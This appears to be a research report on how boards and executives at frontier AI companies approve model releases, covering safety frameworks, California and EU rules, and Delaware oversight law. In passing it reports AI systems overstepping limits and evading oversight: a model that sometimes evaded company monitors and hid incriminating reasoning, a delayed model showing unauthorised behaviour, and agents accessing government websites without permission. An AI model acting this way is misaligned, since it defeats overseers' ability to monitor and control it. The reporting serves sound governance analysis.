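Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to working with outside testers, when they are available, on models it decides need deeper testing. Under the new framework, it "may" seek outside input. The new framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers dangerous models during development. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework, so the company seems to have put its weaker promises in the document that is easier to enforce, as a company's lawyers would probably recommend. Nobody outside OpenAI is therefore likely to enforce some of the stricter rules if the SSC doesn't.

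### Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic

Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision after receiving a risk assessment and a recommendation. Staff first run quick tests to see whether a model might have a dangerous capability, then assess any likely case in depth and rate the risk from low to critical. They must reduce a high or critical risk before release. The board's public policy committee oversees responsible AI in general, but a release does not have to wait for the committee.

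Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, has stricter consequences on paper. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta will not release it until safeguards reduce the risk. If the model would uniquely enable such an attack, Meta will stop developing it. But senior managers decide whether a model belongs in either category, using a range of evidence instead of a fixed test score. They could conclude that a worrying model falls just short without needing any director to agree.

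The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined the directors' role more clearly. Staff wrote one report on the model's capabilities and, if the model needed stronger safeguards, another on whether those safeguards were good enough. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether to proceed. If they chose to, they first had to send their decision and the safeguards report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

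Directors and trustees could therefore learn about a dangerous model in time to object, but the policy set no minimum period for reading the report, so an email on the morning of the launch would apparently have been enough. The second decision-maker, the Responsible Scaling Officer, also adds less independence than the title suggests, because Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in 2024, is one of Anthropic's seven founders.

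Unusually, Anthropic required its board to approve changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, the chief executive can change the Preparedness Framework without board approval. Anthropic's policy still became looser in February 2026, when a revision dropped the company's commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards were not ready. The revised policy relied more on published risk reports and a public plan for improving safety. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

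That argument has some merit, but the change weakens a worried director's position. Under the old policy, the director could point to a rule and ask why management was not following it. Now the director would more often have to show that a particular release was a bad idea, which is much harder to do in a few days.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, made up of people from both companies, that had to approve OpenAI's most capable models before either company deployed them. It was a safety committee, not a committee of directors. Altman misreported its approvals to OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022.

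In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that the joint board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft at first disputed the account.

On paper, the joint board was a stronger check than any in the current frameworks of Google, Microsoft or Meta, because two companies had to agree. It failed because Microsoft had the model, the servers and the users, so it could start a test without asking anyone. The board could refuse a request for approval, but a team that never made one was unlikely to be caught.

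A similar dispute arose over GPT-4 Turbo in 2023. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that Altman had said the model did not need the joint board's review, and that she had checked this with the company's legal chief. An approval rule works only if someone decides correctly which models it covers, and a chief executive who wants to launch a model is badly placed to make that decision.

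Both problems are fairly easy to fix. A company can set up its release software so that nobody can give users access to a new model until an approver signs off, and it can send directors a list of every model that skipped review, with the reasons. None of the five frameworks seems to require either step. OpenAI's current decision-making rules do not mention the Deployment Safety Board, and the SSC has no equivalent authority over Microsoft.

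### What California and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

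SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's "internal governance practices" to ensure that staff follow it. The law does not require directors to approve the framework or any release, so a company can comply with a procedure run entirely by managers. Google's three sentences on governance may be enough to comply.

SB 53's whistleblower rules involve directors more directly. A large developer must provide a way for employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents to report catastrophic dangers anonymously. It must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share that report with the person accused.

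This partly fills a gap at Alphabet, whose committee charters provide an anonymous route for complaints about accounting but not about rigged safety tests. An engineer in California who assesses catastrophic risks should now have such a route, and the directors should see the complaint. But a quarterly report is too slow for a model that is ten days from release, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where California's employment protections may not apply.

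The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to giving boards a role. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, though the Act still applies to it.

Signatories to the code must divide responsibility for severe risks among the people who oversee them, the people who manage them and the people who check that the process works. A company meets the oversight requirement if it assigns oversight to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to a suitable independent body. The code also suggests that someone like the head of internal audit do the checking, much as Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023.

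Google DeepMind writes that responsibilities "are clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", which is close to the code's wording. It does not say whether the RCC, another board committee or an internal council is responsible for oversight. Alphabet may have told the European Commission, because signatories give regulators a fuller version of their framework than they have to publish. If the RCC is responsible, Alphabet could have said so when shareholders asked in 2026 which directors were responsible for AI, instead of answering "as needed".

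OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns oversight of severe risks "for EU purposes" to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. Those directors might be able to keep a model out of Europe, but they have no obvious way to stop OpenAI from training it or releasing it in the United States, as the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could. Naming the SSC instead would be simpler, though European regulators may prefer to deal with the company that is legally responsible in the EU.

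### How OpenAI released Astra

The release of GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented recent test of one of these procedures. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. It had promised in its Preparedness Framework to issue an update before any model reached that level. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the update on August 18 and that new monitoring would add about 20% to computing needs.

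On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later. The April 2025 version of the framework still appears to be the latest, so OpenAI seems to have released its first critical model before finishing its rules for such models.

The test results alone did not settle whether Astra should be released. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyber attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got past this layer of protection. In another test, based on the Hugging Face attack, the earlier model tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

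OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its model Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to release the model, because it behaved better in tests but would be harder to catch if it misbehaved.

Neither document names the person or committee that accepted this risk. The SSC reportedly had the final say, but the public explanation doesn't show whether the committee made the decision or Altman made it alone. OpenAI could have shown that the directors were involved, without exposing security secrets, by adding one sentence with the date of the committee's approval and any conditions it set.

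OpenAI's managers can also stop a model themselves. On September 28, the company said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its own researchers had raised, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. The article does not mention any board committee.

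The delay is good evidence that a company can postpone a release without its directors forcing it to, but weaker evidence of what managers would do under less scrutiny. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had accessed government websites without permission, and AI executives were due at the White House the day after the delay. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, seven weeks after the delay.

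The US government has also influenced OpenAI's releases. In June 2026 it asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman later said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with officials, including the commerce and treasury secretaries, before releasing the model widely (Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026)). He did not describe the changes, but outsiders know which model the government delayed and roughly for how long, which is more than OpenAI has disclosed about either of the SSC's formal delays.

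### Releases and delays at the other companies

Anthropic followed its written procedure fairly closely when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a biological weapon, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, as the policy required.

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, from general release and gave it to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. The decision was cautious, but executives could use the same discretion to release a model. By August, OpenAI was pausing some of its work, while Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were strong enough for it not to slow down (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

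Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling the early version experimental, and published its first safety information about the model several weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its international commitments on transparency. Google may have finished its tests and been slow to write them up, so the delay doesn't prove that it skipped any. But Google's current framework lets the governance function waive a full assessment for "low-risk" releases, such as those to a small group of trusted testers, and a director should want to know who decides which releases are low-risk.

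Meta's best-known delay came in 2025, when it postponed its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, reportedly because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta can evidently hold back a model for months for commercial reasons, but there is no comparable public example of its senior managers doing so because of a dangerous capability. For Microsoft, the India test remains the most revealing case.

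### How outside reviewers rate the companies

The 2025 review that found board-level risk committees at only three of twelve developers scored each developer's safety framework against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, and overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A vague framework could lose many points even if the company's practice was good, so the scores are best read as a measure of what companies have committed to in writing.

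The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the winter 2025 edition, a panel of eight experts used public documents and companies' survey answers to grade 35 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. The panel did not grade Microsoft.

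The ranking is plausible, but the main reason for caution is that it roughly matches how much each company publishes about its decisions. OpenAI describes its procedure at length and Google barely describes its own, but Google's unnamed council might be stricter than Altman. The reviewers cannot tell, because they see the rules and not the meetings. At the end of 2022, a reviewer would probably have given Microsoft and OpenAI credit for the Deployment Safety Board, since the India test was not yet public.

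## Directors' legal duties and who can enforce them

Shareholders who sue can sometimes see what directors discussed before a release, which outside reviewers cannot. In a derivative suit, shareholders bring a claim on the company's behalf, usually against its directors, and any money they win goes to the company. In a suit over a dangerous model, they would most likely claim that directors breached their duty of oversight, which under Delaware law requires directors to try in good faith to monitor the company's central risks. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington, but courts there often look to Delaware decisions for guidance.

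### Caremark, Stone and the need to prove bad faith

In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to run a "corporate system of espionage" to uncover wrongdoing. William Allen, who then headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, read that ruling narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). He concluded that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that gives them timely information, including whether the company is obeying the law. Directors can decide how detailed the system should be, and Allen accepted that no system catches everything.

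Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million over accusations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. To win, its shareholders would have had to show that the directors knew or should have known about the violations, that they made no good-faith effort to stop them, and that this failure caused the losses. Allen thought they would very probably have failed, partly because experts had told the directors that the company's contracts were lawful. He called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

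Allen also distinguished bad decisions from inattention. A court will not hold directors liable for a decision they reached in good faith through a rational process, even if the judge thinks it was stupid. Directors who read an alarming test report, argue about it for two hours and vote to release the model anyway are therefore fairly safe from liability, while those who never arranged to see such reports are more exposed. The duty gives a board good reason to ask about risks, but much less reason to act cautiously on the answers.

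In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions, Delaware's Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach. It said directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. The court treated both as bad faith, and therefore as disloyalty to the company. This matters because Delaware companies can exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

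Bad faith is hard to show because it depends on what directors knew. According to the law firm Goodwin (2019), plaintiffs must show that directors knew they were not doing their jobs or ignored red flags. Plaintiffs usually have to set out specific facts supporting this before they can question anyone under oath.

They must also explain why the board itself should not decide whether to sue, which generally means casting doubt on the impartiality of at least half the directors, or five of ten at Alphabet. A plaintiff there would naturally start with Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Sundar Pichai, then probably look at the long-serving John Doerr and Ram Shriram.

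### What courts expect when a risk is mission critical

The standard became somewhat less forgiving in 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, over a listeria outbreak that killed three people (*Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine, 2019). According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Ten listeria tests came back positive in 2014, but the board's minutes for that year mention none of them. The directors heard only that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. They first discussed the problem two days after the company began recalling products in February 2015.

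Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on general operations but could choose whether to include food safety. According to JD Supra, the court held that this was not enough for a risk that was "essential and mission critical". The board itself has to make an effort to stay informed. Jones Day (2019) stresses that this is a modest requirement, since directors only have to try in good faith to put a reasonable system in place.

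The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. No board committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety, and managers decided what safety information to pass on to the board. The court also allowed a claim that the directors had ignored a red flag by treating the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

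Both decisions came at a stage when the courts had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true, so neither was a final finding that the directors had acted in bad faith. But shareholders gain a great deal of bargaining power when their claims survive that stage.

### Whether frontier-model risk qualifies at Alphabet

A court could quite easily accept that the safety of Google's frontier models is mission critical. Alphabet could argue that no single model is critical to its survival because, unlike Blue Bell, which sold one kind of product, it sells advertising, cloud computing, phones and much else. But Boeing also had several lines of business, and the argument would be awkward for Alphabet because it told its shareholders that AI affects almost everything it does.

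The harder problem for a plaintiff is that oversight claims nearly always involve a company breaking the law, and a business risk that turns out badly is normally not enough. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. The court accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for the company, and the board had allegedly not discussed it for more than two years. But the directors had not let the company break the law, and they had assigned cybersecurity to a committee.

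A similar claim against Alphabet's directors would probably fail for the same reasons. The full board says it discusses AI risk regularly, the Risk and Compliance Committee (RCC) can investigate, and management produces an annual risk assessment. A plaintiff's best argument would be that the RCC's charter gives managers discretion by saying they "may" bring problems to the committee. Blue Bell's managers had the same kind of discretion. But Blue Bell's board had no system at all, and a court would be reluctant to treat an imperfect system as bad faith.

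New AI laws could change this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If Alphabet's directors knowingly let Google release a model without a safety case that its framework required, they would be allowing the company to break the law, and the profit from an early release would be no defence. Delaware's courts have held that directors are disloyal to a company if they knowingly have it make money illegally. A precise framework therefore exposes directors to more legal risk than a vague one, because a plaintiff can more easily show that the company broke it.

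The company must also have suffered a loss. If the misuse of a model cost Alphabet nothing, shareholders could not recover damages on its behalf, however badly the directors had behaved.

### The lawsuit that created Alphabet's risk committee

Alphabet's directors have already faced an oversight suit over antitrust. Two public pension funds, one for Detroit's police and firefighters and one for Bucks County's employees, demanded board records in 2021 and sued that December in federal court in California. Scott+Scott's *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025) lists five claims. The first was against the directors for breaching their duties. Another was against Page, Brin, Pichai and the former chief executive Eric Schmidt for breaching their duties as officers, and a third was against Page, Brin and Schmidt for breaching their duties as controlling shareholders. The other two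 were for unjust enrichment and corporate waste.

The funds alleged that the board had failed for more than a decade to deal with Google's growing antitrust problems in search, advertising and its app store. Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025) argues that product teams made choices that were profitable for their own part of the business, and that nobody responsible for compliance reviewed them. The funds' lawyer, Patrick Coughlin, told the court that board minutes recorded some red flags but no sign of action, and that other problems never reached the directors. These are the plaintiffs' claims, and every defendant denied wrongdoing, but Google had by then lost antitrust trials in all three areas.

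The court paused the case for most of three years while those trials went on. Alphabet gave the funds more than 1.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides held three full days of mediation. Under the settlement they reached in 2025, Alphabet agreed to:

- create the RCC and move oversight of regulation and compliance to it from the audit committee
- spend at least $500 million on compliance over up to ten years
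- keep a Trust & Compliance Council of senior vice presidents, meeting at least quarterly, and a steering committee of vice presidents below it
- place compliance specialists in its product areas and centralise their work
- preserve the internal chat messages of employees who are under a legal hold.

Most of these terms last at least four years from final approval, so Alphabet must keep the RCC until about autumn 2029. The settlement did not require the directors to pay the company anything.

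Alphabet's $500 million commitment does not necessarily require new spending. Judge Rita Lin asked how much of it was new money, and Freshfields' *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), written for Alphabet, confirmed that the figure was a minimum, not an addition to existing plans. At the hearing in July, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025), Lin compared it to promising a teenager an allowance of at least $15 after years of paying $20. Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, then said the company had spent $11 million in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024 on the most comparable programme. Alphabet could therefore meet the commitment by spending $50 million a year, well below its 2024 level, though Feldman expected it to spend the money faster.

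Lin decided the committee was the main benefit. Feldman agreed and said it was "a hundred percent this lawsuit". Coughlin said the two sides had argued about it for a year and a half. Alphabet had started many of the management reforms after the funds sued but before the settlement, and Lin thought government investigations had probably caused them.

Lin also noticed that a new committee does not directly address the funds' central complaint, which was that insiders had captured the board. The RCC also kept the old committee's three directors. Scott+Scott, which was then asking for $80 million in fees, called the RCC unprecedented at a technology company, but Meta had a privacy and product compliance committee until June 2025. Lin approved the settlement on September 30 and awarded $37 million in fees (Eslinger, 2025, *Alphabet Judge OKs $500M Investor Deal But Slashes Fee Ask*). She entered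 final judgment on October 22, the day Alphabet's board adopted the RCC's charter. The court can still enforce the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025).

The settlement could help with AI because it requires the Trust & Compliance Council, one of the approvers named in Google's February 2025 safety framework, to help the RCC monitor compliance and to discuss risks that the company rates high or critical. If the council still reviews models, the RCC now has a regular connection to some of the executives who do so. Feldman also told Lin that within two years most of the money could go to complying with European AI regulation. But these duties are about obeying the law, and releasing a dangerous model can be legal.

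### Meta's privacy settlement

Meta shareholders sued Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and executives in Delaware over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. They wanted the defendants to reimburse the company about $8 billion. Facebook had been under a federal privacy order since 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated the order. The shareholders could therefore point to a specific legal obligation that the directors knew about, which many oversight plaintiffs cannot do.

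The trial opened in July 2025, and the parties settled after the first day, before Zuckerberg had testified. The settlement was for $190 million, a figure disclosed that November. The defendants included Marc Andreessen, who is still on Meta's board, and Reed Hastings, whom Anthropic's trust later chose as a director. The settlement included no finding against any of them.

Meta recovered $190 million, about 2% of what the shareholders had sought, whereas Alphabet got a committee and a spending commitment. Alphabet's result is probably more useful for overseeing models, because a payment does not change what directors hear before a release. Meta's strongest rules on privacy oversight came from the regulator's 2020 order. A trial verdict against the directors might have changed behaviour at all five companies, but after settlements like these, other boards still don't know how much oversight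 is enough.

### Delaware's 2025 amendments

In March 2025, Delaware amended its company law after several businesses had left the state or threatened to. The amendments mostly protect deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. Controlling shareholders also no longer owe damages for carelessness in that role. This benefits Page, Brin and Zuckerberg, although a claim of bad faith against them can still succeed.

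The changes to records access matter more for oversight suits. Shareholders with a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing can still demand board minutes and the materials that directors received. They can now rarely get emails unless the company failed to keep formal records or they can show a compelling need.

That would not have stopped the Blue Bell case, in which the minutes were damaging because they never mentioned listeria. The Alphabet funds also based their first complaint on board materials. But a shareholder would struggle to discover that an executive had sent a director a private message warning about a model. The change gives directors who want to protect themselves more reason to keep thorough minutes, but it also gives executives more reason to share bad news outside board materials.

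Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the amendments in February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*. The case concerned the protections for controlling shareholders' deals and whether they apply to past transactions, so the court did not rule on the new limits on records.

### Public benefit and charity law

Because OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, their directors must also balance profit with the public interest. Delaware law makes this duty easy to satisfy. An informed director with no personal interest in a decision complies if someone of sound judgment would have approved it. Delaying a release by six weeks for safety would easily meet this standard, but so would most decisions to release.

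Only shareholders can sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance profit against other interests. They must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it restructured in 2025, so a plaintiff would have needed $10 billion of stock at that value. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 reduced its threshold to $2 million, which any large pension fund can meet. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust still can't sue because the one share it holds has no economic value.

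A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce the Foundation's charitable duties and the promises OpenAI made to them in 2025, including a promise to consider only the mission in safety decisions. They don't need to own shares, ask the board's permission or wait for the company to lose money. No public official has a comparable role at the other four companies, where an attorney general has to rely on ordinary laws such as SB 53 or the public nuisance law that California is using against OpenAI. But attorneys general are elected politicians with many other cases, and these two allowed the restructuring that weakened the Foundation's control.

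| Who could sue | At which companies | Over what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, on the company's behalf | All five | Bad-faith failure to monitor, or knowingly breaking the law | Usually after the company has lost money |
| Shareholders above the threshold | OpenAI and Anthropic | Failure to balance profit with the public benefit | Before harm in principle, but the standard is very lenient |
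| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | OpenAI | The Foundation's charitable duties and the 2025 commitments | Before or after harm |
| California's attorney general | Developers that SB 53 covers | Breaking a published safety framework | After a violation, even if nobody is hurt |
| People a model has injured | All five | Their own injuries, but not the directors' duties | After harm |

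A shareholder could in theory ask a court to block a release that would break the law. But if the release is ten days away, the shareholder probably won't know about the test result. The company also has five business days to answer a demand for records before the shareholder can sue to get them. An attorney general could seek an emergency order much faster, but would first have to hear about the danger, most likely from an employee.
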